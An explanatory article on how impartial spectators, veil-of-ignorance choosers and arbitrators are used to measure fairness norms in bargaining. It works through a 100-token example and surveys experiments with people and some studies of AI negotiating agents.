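# Impartial spectators and arbitrators as a way to measure fairness norms in bargaining

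## What separates a disagreement about fairness from haggling?

When two sides of a negotiation ask for more than there is to share, they may hold different views of what is fair, or each may simply be trying to get more. Researchers study this old difficulty by using impartial roles to measure what people, and lately AI systems, regard as a fair division. They ask someone to split money or goods between two others, to settle a dispute, or to choose a division before learning which side will be theirs. They then compare that choice, made with no side to favour, with what the same person asks for in their own negotiation.

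The surplus is what the two sides can share if they agree and lose if they do not. The disagreement point is what each gets without an agreement. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the subject its modern form by reducing a two-person negotiation to the payoffs the pair could reach together and the payoffs they fall back on, which he set at zero. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs the consent of both parties, while either party can bring about the disagreement point alone by refusing.

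A stakeholder is a party whose own payoff depends on the division, and its demand is the share it asks for itself. In the Nash demand game, a very simple model of negotiation, two stakeholders name their demands at the same time. If the demands fit within the surplus, each stakeholder gets what it asked for. If not, both get the disagreement point. When the disagreement point is zero, two people who each ask for $6 out of $10 get nothing, though either would have preferred $4. Game theory gives them little help in choosing a demand, because any two demands that add up to exactly the surplus are in equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its demand alone. A split of $5 and $5 is an equilibrium, and so is $9 and $1. Both sides want to reach one of these equilibria, but they prefer different ones.

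### One hundred tokens and four rules

Suppose A and B have 100 tokens to divide. A token is worth $1 to A and $2 to B, and B can use at most 60 tokens. A earned 80 of the tokens through earlier work and B earned 20, but neither gets anything unless they agree on a division. A fairness norm is a rule for how a surplus should be divided, and at least four such rules could reasonably apply here. If A gets *a* tokens, B gets 100 − *a* tokens, worth 2(100 − *a*) dollars.

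The Nash solution is the division with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. The product here is *a* × 2(100 − *a*), which peaks at *a* = 50. A gets $50 and B gets $100, for a product of 5,000. Moving ten tokens in either direction lowers the product to 4,800.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. A could get at most $100, from all 100 tokens, and B could get at most $120, from the 60 tokens it can use. If A receives *a* tokens, the rule requires *a*/100 = 2(100 − *a*)/120, which gives *a* = 62.5. A then gets $62.50 and B gets $75, each 62.5% of that party's maximum.

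Equal money, which theorists call the egalitarian rule, gives both parties the same gain, so *a* = 2(100 − *a*) and *a* = 66.7. Proportionality to earnings gives A the 80 tokens it earned and B the 20 it earned.

| Rule | A's tokens | B's tokens | A's money | B's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | $50 | $100 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 62.5 | 37.5 | $62.50 | $75 |
| Equal money | 66.7 | 33.3 | $66.67 | $66.67 |
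| Proportional to earnings | 80 | 20 | $80 | $40 |

The example has three asymmetries, and each moves exactly one rule away from an even split. If a token were worth $1 to both parties, equal money would mean 50 tokens each. Without the limit on what B can use, B's maximum would be $200 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would also be 50 tokens each. If A and B had each earned 50 tokens, proportionality would give the same split. The Nash solution is 50 tokens each with or without these asymmetries.

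That steadiness follows from two of the properties Nash required of a solution. The first is that the units in which a party measures its payoff should not affect the physical division, so B's doubled value per token makes no difference (the example treats dollars as the measure of how much each party wants something). The second is that removing possibilities the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice, so the 60-token limit makes no difference either. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this second requirement with another, that a party should never end up worse off when the possibilities expand and the other side's maximum stays the same. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-money rules all depend only on payoffs, so who earned the tokens is irrelevant to them. Kıbrıs notes that theorists have criticised this dependence, since two negotiations with the same attainable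 payoffs and the same disagreement point must then have the same solution, however different their histories.

People facing a similar problem have tended to split the money equally. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes a 1975 experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which ten pairs of students divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that each received 40 cents. The Nash solution is 30 chips each. Ten other pairs split a dollar under a rule that one player could take no more than 60 cents. All ten split it evenly, although the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have given the unrestricted player 62.5 cents.

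In an earlier experiment by Roth and Malouf, players bargained anonymously by computer over lottery tickets. One player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got an average of 34.6 percentage points more of the tickets. A 50-point lead would have equalized their expected winnings, while the Nash solution predicts an equal split of the tickets. When each player knew only their own prize, the lead disappeared.

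So bargainers who know both prizes tend toward equal money. The player with the smaller prize may have thought equal money was fair, or may have seized on an argument that favored them and that only someone who knew both prizes could make.

### A demand for 70 tokens

Suppose A now asks for 70 tokens and B asks for 50. The demands total 120, so under the rules of the demand game both get nothing. None of the four rules gives A 70 tokens, but A could easily have reached that number from any of them. A might believe in equal money and have rounded up from 66.7. It might think an even split of the tokens is fair and have added 20 in the hope that B would give way. It might believe its work entitles it to 80 and have conceded ten to get a deal. Or A might have no view about fairness and expect B to ask for 30, in which case 70 is the best reply.

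B's 50 is no easier to interpret. It is the Nash solution and an even split of the tokens, but it is also the most that any of the four rules would give B, so a haggler looking for a respectable number would pick it.

The reasons parties give are only limited evidence of whether they disagree about fairness or are haggling. Kıbrıs describes a game, devised by Eric van Damme, in which each party must back its demand with a bargaining rule. If the two rules conflict, the procedure removes any payoffs that would give either party more than it asked for, then applies both rules again, and so on. The players care only about their own payoffs, yet for a large class of rules, both cite the Nash solution in the only equilibrium. An onlooker could mistake this for a shared principle of fairness.

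Sincere views about fairness do change bargaining outcomes, though. Birkeland and Tungodden (2014), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, show in a model that two bargainers who care strongly about fairness, but differ about what is fair, may fail to agree. An earlier version, also titled *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, contrasts this with the standard model, in which bargainers who care only about their own money always reach agreement. In the demand game, however, even these bargainers can fail to agree, because each has to guess what the other will demand. The earlier version also finds that a fairness-minded bargainer gets an outcome closer to their own principle when the opponent is purely selfish. This makes motives harder to infer from behaviour, because a selfish bargainer may have a reason to fake a concern for fairness.

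Even an equal demand can come from something other than a fairness norm. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of language models negotiating over shared resources, both agents requested identical quantities in 12.5% of rounds. Almost half of those rounds ended in a worse outcome than the pair could have reached, because the agents had different projects and an uneven allocation would have served both better. The study treats the equal split as a shortcut, a safe choice that lets each agent avoid finding out what the other needs. People may also mix fairness with convenience. The human players in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) tended to offer one chip for one chip, and their later accounts of their aims included both coordination and fairness.

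Some failures to agree involve neither norms nor haggling. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, one of whom proposed a single plan that needed a unanimous vote to pass. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups gained under each plan, mutually beneficial agreements rose from 6 in 60 games to 31 in 60, even though the proposer could already see the underlying payoffs.

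### Normative disagreement between learning agents

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study how AI systems can reach outcomes that benefit everyone involved. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, they call a clash of principles "normative disagreement". They imagine two companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them and release the systems without agreeing on how to divide the gains. A welfare function scores each outcome by both parties' payoffs, and it is impartial if the score stays the same when the parties swap places. They define normative disagreement as the case where the companies have trained their systems on inconsistent welfare functions.

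Suppose two players want to attend a concert together, either Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Someone who follows the utilitarian rule of adding up payoffs will favour Bach, 5 against 4. (In the token example, this rule would give B all 60 tokens B can use and leave A with 40.) Someone who looks to the worse-off player will favour Stravinsky, 2 against 1. A coin toss that both can see gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product available and so are the Nash solution. These rules can disagree because the game is asymmetric. In a symmetric game, where the players' positions are interchangeable, every impartial welfare function recommends the same thing as long as the players can toss such a coin.

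Welfare functions depend only on payoffs, so this definition cannot account for A's claim to have earned 80 tokens. A broader definition that can account for it treats normative disagreement as a difference between the divisions that two agents would each choose from an impartial position.

Stastny and colleagues then trained agents in four games. The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid each have one obvious way to cooperate, while a repeated version of the concert game and a modified coin game have several. The researchers used two learning methods. In LOLA, which has no explicit welfare function, each agent takes into account how its own learning affects the other's. In the second method, a version of tit-for-tat, each agent learns to maximise a welfare function that the researchers specify, and punishes its partner when it detects a defection.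 In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents that had trained apart typically still cooperated. In the other two, the bargaining games, agents that had trained apart did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if their welfare functions matched, and much worse if they differed.

The repeated concert game is the clearest of these cases because no player can gain by holding out for a mismatch. A difference in norms was enough to make the players lose the surplus, without any haggling.

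In the modified coin game, the players earn the largest total by always taking a coin that they must reach together, but one player profits more from it. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the worse-off player can therefore sometimes take a different coin for itself. The tit-for-tat agents classed some of these moves as defection and punished them, even though the moves served an impartial principle.

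The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. The agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to be following a different function from its own, the agent draws again from the set, and it punishes only after checking whether a difference in norms explains the partner's behavior. In the modified coin game, one pair with mismatched norms scored 0.12 on a scale where 0 is a failure to cooperate and 1 is the best possible outcome under one of the welfare functions in use. Making one member adaptive raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which member it was.

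Oddly, when the same two norms were swapped between the players, they scored 0.92 with no adaptation. Stastny and colleagues do not explain this, but the token example suggests a possible reason. If A believes in earnings and B in the Nash solution, they ask for 80 and 50, and the deal fails. If they swap beliefs, they ask for 50 and 20, which leaves 30 tokens unclaimed. Different norms make demands incompatible only when each party's norm favours its own side.

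The drawback of flexibility is that an agent willing to follow either norm ends up following the inequality-averse one whenever its partner will accept nothing else. Stastny and colleagues argue that this problem is not limited to their algorithm, because a policy that reaches efficient outcomes with partners who hold many different norms is no longer in equilibrium, so some partner can exploit it.

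The best response to the demands of 70 and 50 depends on what caused them. If A sincerely thinks 70 is fair and B sincerely thinks 50 is fair, good remedies include adaptiveness, a conversation about principles, or a compromise in which each gives up ten. Pressure is a poor remedy because each side may mistake the other's firmness for cheating and retaliate, much as the tit-for-tat agents did. If both think 50 is fair and A has added 20, they have no principles to reconcile. An adaptive B would mistake A's 70 for a norm and give way, and A would learn to ask for more next time. In this case it helps to make overasking unprofitable, for instance by holding firm or by sending the case to an arbitrator who must pick the more reasonable of the two demands.

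The researchers knew which norm each tit-for-tat agent followed because they had built it in. They don't have this knowledge about a human bargainer, or about a language model, where any habits of division came from training done mostly for other purposes. In those cases, researchers have to measure the norm separately from the demand.

### Asking someone with nothing to gain

One way to do that is to ask A to divide the tokens between two strangers, C and D, when A gets no share. C is in A's position and D is in B's, with the same values per token, the same 60-token limit, and the same earnings of 80 and 20. If A gives C 50 tokens, its demand for 70 in its own negotiation needs further explanation.

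Long before the experiments, Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. He believed that self-love distorts people's view of their own case and that imagining the spectator corrects this distortion.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class or talents. People who don't know which position they will hold cannot design the rules to benefit it. John Harsanyi started from a similar position but reached a different principle.

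In experiments, a spectator is someone who divides a surplus between others and gains nothing from the choice. An arbitrator is a third party who rules on a dispute between stakeholders, usually after seeing their claims. A person behind a veil of ignorance chooses a division or a rule before learning which role they will have. An agent may choose different divisions in these positions, but the division it chooses in any of them is its impartial norm.

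An agent's demand can differ from its impartial norm for two reasons. Suppose A, as a spectator, gives 50 tokens to the person in a position that A then learns is its own. Asked again what would be fair, A now answers 62, perhaps because the earlier work has come to seem more important, and then demands 70. The 12 tokens between 50 and 62 are the judgment shift, which is the share an agent calls fair for itself once it knows its role, minus the share its impartial norm gives that role. The 8 tokens between 62 and 70 are the markup, which is the demand minus the share the agent calls fair for itself. A markup can be negative, as it is for someone who thinks 80 fair and asks for 70. A large positive markup is what is ordinarily called haggling. The judgment shift is harder to classify because A may sincerely believe that 62 is fair. A researcher who compared only the spectator's 50 with the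 demand of 70 would attribute all 20 tokens to bluff.

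## How do impartial roles work, and do they agree with one another?

The spectator, arbitrator and veil-of-ignorance roles remove self-interest in different ways, and people do not always give the same answer in each. This affects any estimate of A's judgment shift, which starts from the 50 tokens that A chose as a spectator. If A would have chosen 60 behind a veil of ignorance, or 55 as an arbitrator, the estimate changes with the role, even though A bargains the same way.

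### Spectators

Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) ran a recent version of the standard spectator experiment in *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?* 880 online workers spent five minutes turning three-letter words into number codes. The researchers then paired the workers at random and gave $6 to one member of each pair and nothing to the other. In some pairs the $6 went to whoever had coded more words, and in others a coin flip decided. The spectators were 271 MBA students at Cornell University. They saw who had won and how, and could move any amount from the winner to the loser in steps of 50 cents.

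The students gained nothing from their choices, but the researchers picked one of each student's decisions at random and paid a pair of workers accordingly. Each student decided on three pairs. In one pair the winner had performed better, and in another the winner was chosen by a coin flip. In the third pair the winner also won by luck, but the loser gained only 50 cents for every dollar taken from the winner.

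Preuss and colleagues define three types of spectator. An egalitarian equalises earnings whether they came from luck or performance. A libertarian leaves earnings unchanged in both cases. A meritocrat equalises earnings that came from luck but redistributes less when the winner performed better.

A single decision cannot reveal a spectator's type, since someone who splits the money evenly after a coin flip could be an egalitarian or a meritocrat, so researchers usually compare groups. They estimate the share of egalitarians from the spectators who equalise after a performance contest, and the share of libertarians from those who take nothing from a lucky winner. For meritocrats, they take the share who favour the winner after a performance contest and subtract the share who do so after a coin flip.

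By this method, 9.9% of the MBA students were egalitarians, 23.2% were libertarians and 22.6% were meritocrats. The remaining 44.3% fit none of the definitions, compared with about 19% in four samples of the US public. Many students in this remaining group took more from lucky winners than from better performers, but still left the lucky winners with more than the losers.

The students also left more inequality in place than the public did. For two people, the Gini coefficient is the gap between their payments divided by the total, so 0 means equality and 1 means one person has everything. After a coin flip, the students' average was 0.43, equivalent to splitting $6 into $4.29 and $1.71. The pooled figure for the public was 0.29, or $3.87 and $2.13. After a performance contest, the figures were closer, at 0.61 for the students and 0.57 for the public. Making redistribution wasteful raised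 the students' Gini by 0.21, compared with 0.01 in the one public sample that faced the same cost.

The comparison with the public is less reliable than the averages suggest. Across the four public samples, Ginis in the coin-flip condition ranged from 0.16 to 0.46, and the estimated share of libertarians ranged from 9% to 40%. The highest Gini came from a New York Fed consumer survey, whose respondents accepted more inequality than the MBA students in both the luck and performance conditions. Because results varied this much among samples from one country doing roughly the same task, a single spectator study gives only a rough idea of how common a norm is. The evidence for the students' reaction to waste is stronger, since Cornell business undergraduates reacted almost identically.

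Norms also vary between countries. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) found that the meritocratic view is most common in the West and that the other two views have substantial support in many countries.

### Where the design came from

Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, compared detached third parties with people who divided earnings between themselves and someone else. The third parties tended to reward people only for what they could control. Konow used the comparison to study self-deception about fairness.

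In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues tried to infer people's fairness norms without using spectators. They gave 96 Norwegian business students money to invest, and chance determined whether an investment doubled or quadrupled. Each student in a pair then proposed how to divide the pair's joint income, and the researchers carried out one of the two proposals at random.

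Suppose one student invests 200 kroner at the high rate and produces 800, while the other invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. A strict egalitarian gives each of them 500. A libertarian gives them what they produced, 800 and 200. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their investment but not for their luck with the rate, so the student who made two thirds of the investment gets two thirds of the income, or 667. (Liberal egalitarians in this sense are close relatives of the meritocrats in later studies.)

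Cappelen and colleagues assumed that a person likes money but dislikes straying from their own fairness ideal, and that the dislike grows faster as the deviation grows. If *X* is the total income, *m* the share the person thinks fair for themselves, *γ* the weight on money and *β* the weight on fairness, the person asks for

*y* = *m* + *γX*/*β*.

The second term is a markup that shrinks toward zero as a person cares more about fairness. If a person doesn't care about fairness at all, the formula no longer applies and they take everything.

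But the researchers observe only *y*. Of the 96 students, 75 offered the other person less than any of the three ideals required, so the researchers could not tell from their choices which ideal they held. Cappelen and colleagues could still estimate the mix in the whole group from how offers changed across situations: 43.5% strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. These estimates depend on the assumed formula. A spectator has no reason to add a markup, so a researcher can read each person's *m* directly from the choice, without the formula. However, Cappelen and colleagues cautioned that people without a stake need not show that they would give anything up for the ideal they endorse, so their answers may be very sensitive to how the researcher frames the question.

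*Just Luck*, a 2013 experiment by Cappelen, Konow, Sørensen and Tungodden, included both stakeholders and spectators. Participants chose between safe and risky ways of earning money, and people in both roles then divided the results. Many in each role distinguished between inequality caused by luck and inequality caused by different choices. Preuss and colleagues cite this experiment as the model for their own.

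### Choosing behind a veil

Unlike a spectator, someone choosing behind a veil has a stake in the result. With the 100 tokens, a researcher would describe the positions of A and B, ask for a division, and then flip a coin to decide which position the chooser gets. The chooser doesn't know which position to favour, but self-interest can still influence the division because it is also a gamble over the chooser's own payoff.

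Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about how to approach that gamble. Harsanyi argued that an impartial person should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, and should maximise expected utility, which is the same as maximising average utility. If utility is money, this leads to the utilitarian division of 40 tokens for A and 60 for B. Rawls thought that people behind the veil had no basis for assigning such probabilities and too much to lose by guessing. He had them follow maximin, which makes the worst outcome as good as possible, so they would divide the tokens to give A and B equal money.

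Between these two lie all the people who dislike risk to some degree.

| Chooser's attitude to risk | A's tokens | Payoff as A | Payoff as B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | 40 | $40 | $120 | $80 |
| Moderate dislike | 50 | $50 | $100 | $75 |
| Stronger dislike | 58.6 | $58.60 | $82.80 | $70.70 |
| Maximin | 66.7 | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

The second row uses the logarithm of money as utility, and the third uses minus one divided by money. In both cases, an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. The logarithm gives exactly the Nash solution, because the sum of the logarithms of two amounts is largest where the product of the amounts is largest.

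As the table shows, someone who only wants money and has no view about fairness could choose anything from 40 to 66.7 tokens for A, depending on how much they dislike risk. This is the main confound in the veil design. If A picks 50 behind the veil, the choice could reflect a fairness norm or a moderate dislike of gambling.

A choice of 80 tokens for A, in proportion to earnings, would reveal much more about the chooser's motives. It pays $80 in A's role and $40 in B's. Giving A 40 tokens pays $40 in A's role and $120 in B's, so the worst outcome is the same and the best is better, with the same odds. Anyone interested only in their own money would prefer to give A 40 tokens, whatever their attitude to risk. A veiled chooser who gives A 80 must therefore care about who earned the tokens.

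Harsanyi's main objection to maximin was that it lets a trivial gain for the worst-off person outweigh any loss to others. Under maximin, a division of $30 and $31 is better than one of $29 and $300. Rawls replied that he meant the rule for the basic institutions of a society, where a person's whole life is at stake, and not for small-scale choices. On that view, a student who departs from maximin over a few dollars isn't evidence against Rawls.

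### Three impartial roles in one experiment

In *Whose impartiality?*, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010) compared a veil of ignorance with two kinds of spectator. Their 192 participants, undergraduates at a German university, worked in groups of three stakeholders and one third party. In each of 12 rounds, the stakeholders received endowments totalling 120 units, with 100 units worth €10. An arbitrary procedure decided who got the low, medium and high endowments, which were 0, 20 and 100 in the most unequal round. All four group members then proposed how to divide another 180 units among the stakeholders, and one proposal, chosen at random, took effect. The stakeholders knew the three endowments but not which was their own.

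The third parties got 60 units whatever they proposed, plus an endowment. Aguiar and colleagues call one group ideal observers and the other impartial spectators. Ideal observers always had an endowment of 40. Impartial spectators drew a low, medium or high endowment, as the stakeholders did, and knew which they had drawn. In the published version of 2013, Aguiar and colleagues renamed the two groups detached observers and involved spectators.

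The stakeholders' endowments and the extra units always came to 300, so equality meant 100 each. In the most unequal round, this required adding 100, 80 and 0 units to the three endowments. Aguiar and colleagues treat equality as the just result because nobody had done anything to deserve a higher endowment. Detached observers chose equality in 68% of their decisions, veiled stakeholders in 57% and involved spectators in 54%. Inequality, measured by the standard deviation of final amounts, was on average 45% higher under veiled stakeholders than under detached observers, and 68% higher under involved spectators.

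Attitudes to risk are one possible explanation for the veiled stakeholders' choices. Each stakeholder was equally likely to be in any of the three positions, so every division gave the same average payoff of 100 units and only the spread differed. A stakeholder who disliked risk would equalise the payoffs, while one who enjoyed it would give all 180 units to the position with the highest endowment. Stakeholders who described themselves as more willing to take risks did choose less equal divisions.

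Aguiar and colleagues found no significant link of this kind among the third parties, who faced no risk. But the estimated effects on the decision to depart from equality were fairly close, at 0.17 for stakeholders, 0.14 for involved spectators and 0.11 for detached observers. The first estimate came from 156 people and the others from 42 each, so sample size may explain most of the difference in significance. People who enjoy risk may mind inequality less, even between strangers.

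When involved spectators departed from equality, they favoured the stakeholder whose position matched their own, even though they could not gain by it. Low-endowed spectators gave the low-endowed stakeholder about 20 units more than detached observers did. The corresponding differences were 18 units for the medium position and 7 for the high one. In a regression with controls, the favouritism was significant at the 5% level for low-endowed spectators and only at the 10% level for the others.

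Detached observers sometimes accept more inequality than people who imagine themselves affected, as in two earlier studies that Aguiar and colleagues cite. Traub and coauthors (2005) found that umpires minded inequality much less than people choosing an income distribution they imagined living in. Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner (2009) found people more willing to accept transfers from poor to rich when they judged from outside. Differences in stakes may explain why findings conflict. A student may enjoy gambling with a few euros, while someone who imagines their whole income at risk will probably want insurance. If so, a veil of ignorance can make the same person look more or less egalitarian than they are, depending on the stakes.

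### Arbitrators

An arbitrator who has seen the parties' claims may split the difference. For example, if A demands 70 tokens and B offers A 50, the arbitrator gives A 60. If A had demanded 90, the arbitrator would have given A 70. A researcher who used these rulings to measure the arbitrator's fairness norm would partly be measuring how much A demanded.

Professional arbitrators have another reason to compromise. The parties often have a say in who hears their case, so an arbitrator who angers one side may lose future work.

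Most of the classic evidence comes from pay disputes in the United States. In conventional arbitration the arbitrator can set any wage, while in final-offer arbitration the arbitrator must pick one side's offer. Awards in conventional arbitration often fall between the two offers. Arbitrators may be splitting the difference, but Farber (1981) pointed out that the parties could also produce this pattern, because those who can guess what an arbitrator thinks is right will place their offers on either side of it.

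Ashenfelter and Bloom (1984), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, studied police pay disputes in New Jersey, which used both conventional and final-offer arbitration. They found that the same arbitrator preferences could account for awards under both systems. Unions won about two thirds of the final-offer cases, but this was not evidence that arbitrators favoured them, since the unions had made more cautious offers than the employers. One can therefore infer little about an arbitrator's norm from who wins without also knowing how reasonable the offers were.

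Bazerman (1985), in *Norms of Distributive Justice in Interest Arbitration*, gave practising arbitrators invented wage disputes in which he varied the facts and the offers. The arbitrators tended to adjust the existing wage rather than working out a fair wage from scratch or choosing the midpoint between the offers. They also differed in the norms they followed. Starting from the existing wage is impartial in the sense that the arbitrator gains nothing from it, but it protects whichever side did well in the past.

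In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, Farber and Bazerman (1986) analysed arbitrators' decisions in 25 such cases. In their model, the arbitrator forms a view of the appropriate award from the facts alone. Under conventional arbitration, the award is a weighted average of that view and the parties' offers, with less weight on the offers the further apart they are. The data supported the model, and the estimated appropriate awards were much the same under conventional and final-offer arbitration.

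To illustrate with invented weights, suppose an arbitrator thinks, based on the facts, that A should get 50 tokens. A asks for 70 and B offers A 50, so the midpoint is 60. If the arbitrator gives equal weight to the midpoint and their own figure, A gets 55. If A asks for 90 instead, the midpoint rises to 70, but if the arbitrator then puts 80% of the weight on their own figure, A gets 54. A more extreme demand therefore may not get A more, although both rulings still differ from the arbitrator's own view. Under final-offer rules with the original claims, the arbitrator would choose B's offer, and an observer would learn only that the arbitrator's preferred figure was below 60.

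Arbitration can therefore reveal a norm, but only through many cases in which the parties' claims vary independently of the facts. Hypothetical cases make this possible, but they remove the arbitrators' incentive to rule in ways that get them hired again. That incentive may affect how much arbitrators agree with one another, as well as how much they compromise within a case. If parties avoid arbitrators whose awards are unusual, arbitrators have a reason to make similar awards even when their private views differ.

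### Bias without a stake

The involved spectators' favouritism shows that people can take sides even when they have nothing to gain. Spectators' decisions can also depend on how the question is asked, as Cappelen, Hole and colleagues feared.

Telle and Tjøtta (2023), in *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, tested this at the University of Bergen with 206 online spectators. Two workers had each turned down a guaranteed $1.40 for an even chance of winning $4. One had won and the other had got nothing. In the baseline version, spectators typed how much of the $4 to give to the loser, which could be zero. The other version allowed the same outcomes, but spectators first chose between "I want to redistribute" and "I do not want to redistribute", and typed an amount only if they chose to redistribute.

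The share who redistributed nothing rose from 12.3% to 38.0%. The share who split the money evenly fell from 41.5% to 31.0%, and the average Gini rose from 0.42 to 0.56. Preuss and colleagues classify spectators who take nothing from a lucky winner as libertarians, so changing the response format alone could triple the estimated number of libertarians.

Some of the effect may come from confusion in the baseline version. Twelve of its 106 spectators gave the loser all $4, compared with one of 100 in the other version. Two coders who read the spectators' explanations put nearly all of these twelve explanations in the category for unclear or unrelated reasons. If all twelve spectators had misread the box and meant the winner to keep everything, the true baseline figure would be about 24%, and the effect would be a little over half as large, which is still considerable for one extra click.

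Telle and Tjøtta offer several explanations. The extra option may have given spectators a comfortable way to avoid a decision, or led them to think that the researchers considered not interfering appropriate. It may also have brought a different norm to mind. The share of spectators who justified their choice by the rules of the game, for example by noting that both workers had chosen to gamble, rose from about 11% to about 33%. If this last explanation is right, the spectators were sincere in both versions, but they held more than one norm and the question influenced which one they applied.

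Spectators who hold the same norm can also disagree about the facts. *Fairness and limited information* (Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden, 2022) studies spectators who see what two workers earned but not how much of it was luck. Suppose workers perform at 50 on average, luck and performance vary equally, and two workers earned 80 and 20. A meritocrat who reasons correctly will guess that the first worker was probably both better and luckier than average, and will divide the 100 at roughly 65 and 35. A meritocrat who ignores the earnings as evidence will guess that both performed at 50 and split the money evenly, as an egalitarian would. One who overlooks luck will assume the earnings reflect performance and leave them at 80 and 20, as a libertarian would.

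All three want to reward performance. In the experiment, a large majority of spectators agreed on the meritocratic division when they had full information, but they disagreed considerably when they saw only earnings. In that case, those who reacted more strongly to the earnings left more inequality. A researcher who wants to measure norms should therefore tell spectators how the earnings arose, or at least find out what they believe about it.

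Mistaken beliefs can also bias spectators' decisions in one direction. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, asked 1,170 Americans to divide the earnings of competing workers. In one version, a coin flip might have decided the winner. In the other, each worker's output had been multiplied by a random number, so one could have had an unfair advantage. The spectators took 27.6% of the earnings from winners who might have won by coin flip, but only 23.3% from winners who might have had a better multiplier.

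The gap between the two versions arose because spectators underestimated the effect of small advantages. When most workers perform about equally well, a slightly better multiplier changes the winner in many pairs, and a further increase changes it in fewer. Spectators reacted as though each increase mattered equally. When Preuss and colleagues told them how likely the better performer was to have won, the gap shrank. The error had favoured people with a head start, although the spectators had no stake in the result.

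### Impartial judgment as imagined bargaining

Each of these biases is, at least in principle, a departure from some impartial view that better instructions could bring out. In *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024), Levine, Chater and colleagues argue that much of moral judgment approximates what the people affected would agree to if they could negotiate. Since real negotiation takes time and effort, people imagine how it would go, or fall back on rules that have worked as agreements before. If this is right, norms are harder to separate from bargaining.

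In one study, participants considered a case in which someone could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour couldn't be reached. They tended to find this acceptable if the neighbour received a large enough share of the money, as we would expect if they were asking what the neighbour would have agreed to. Simple property rules and the sum of everyone's welfare predicted their answers less well.

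If spectators reason in this way, their divisions could reflect the parties' bargaining power. Suppose C and D can share $100 and value money equally, but without an agreement C gets $40 and D gets nothing. The Nash solution gives C $70, which is the $40 plus half of the remaining $60. A spectator who imagines the negotiation may call $70 fair, while one who thinks only of equal payments will say $50.

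Levine and colleagues accept that this account has limits. Bargaining theory predicts that a worker with no alternatives may agree to terrible pay, yet many people think such a deal is wrong. Several commentaries published with the article in 2026 dispute the account more broadly, including the idea that people simulate a negotiation at all.

A researcher can check for this by changing C's fallback while keeping everyone's work and needs the same. If a spectator gives C more as the fallback improves, the spectator's norm already allows for bargaining strength. If such a spectator gave C $70 and later demanded $70 in C's position, the demand would match their impartial norm. The same demand from a spectator who had given C $50 would be $20 above theirs.

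## Does knowing one's side change what one calls fair?

As a spectator, A gave 50 tokens to the person in one position, but after learning that this position was its own, it called 62 fair. Psychologists call this kind of shift a self-serving bias. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an early demonstration by Messick and Sentis (1979), who told people that one worker had been paid $25 for 7 hours and asked what another should get for 10 hours. The average answer was $35.24 when people were told that the 10 hours were their own and $30.29 when the hours were the other person's.

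Pay in proportion to hours would be $35.71. On average, people chose almost exactly proportional pay when it favoured them and about halfway between proportional and equal pay when it didn't. The lower average could also arise if half the people paid by the hour and the other half paid both workers the same.

### The motorcycle case

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested whether a bias like this makes negotiations fail. Pairs of participants negotiated over a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned the roles of plaintiff and defendant and gave both sides the same 27 pages of testimony. According to Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the defendant started with $10, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1.

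The pair had 30 minutes and made simultaneous bids every five minutes. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. If a pair never settled, a judge who had read the same material decided the case. The judge awarded $30,560, and by then each side had paid $25,000 in fees, so the plaintiff received $0.56 and the defendant $4.44. An immediate settlement at the judge's figure would have given them $3.06 and $6.94, so the surplus was the $5 saved in fees.

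Before negotiating, participants wrote down what settlement they thought was fair from the standpoint of a neutral third party, and guessed what the judge had awarded. To encourage honest guesses, they earned a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of the true award. In a series of such experiments, plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice those of defendants, and pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had found a similar link between biased fairness judgments and the length of strikes in a simulated negotiation.

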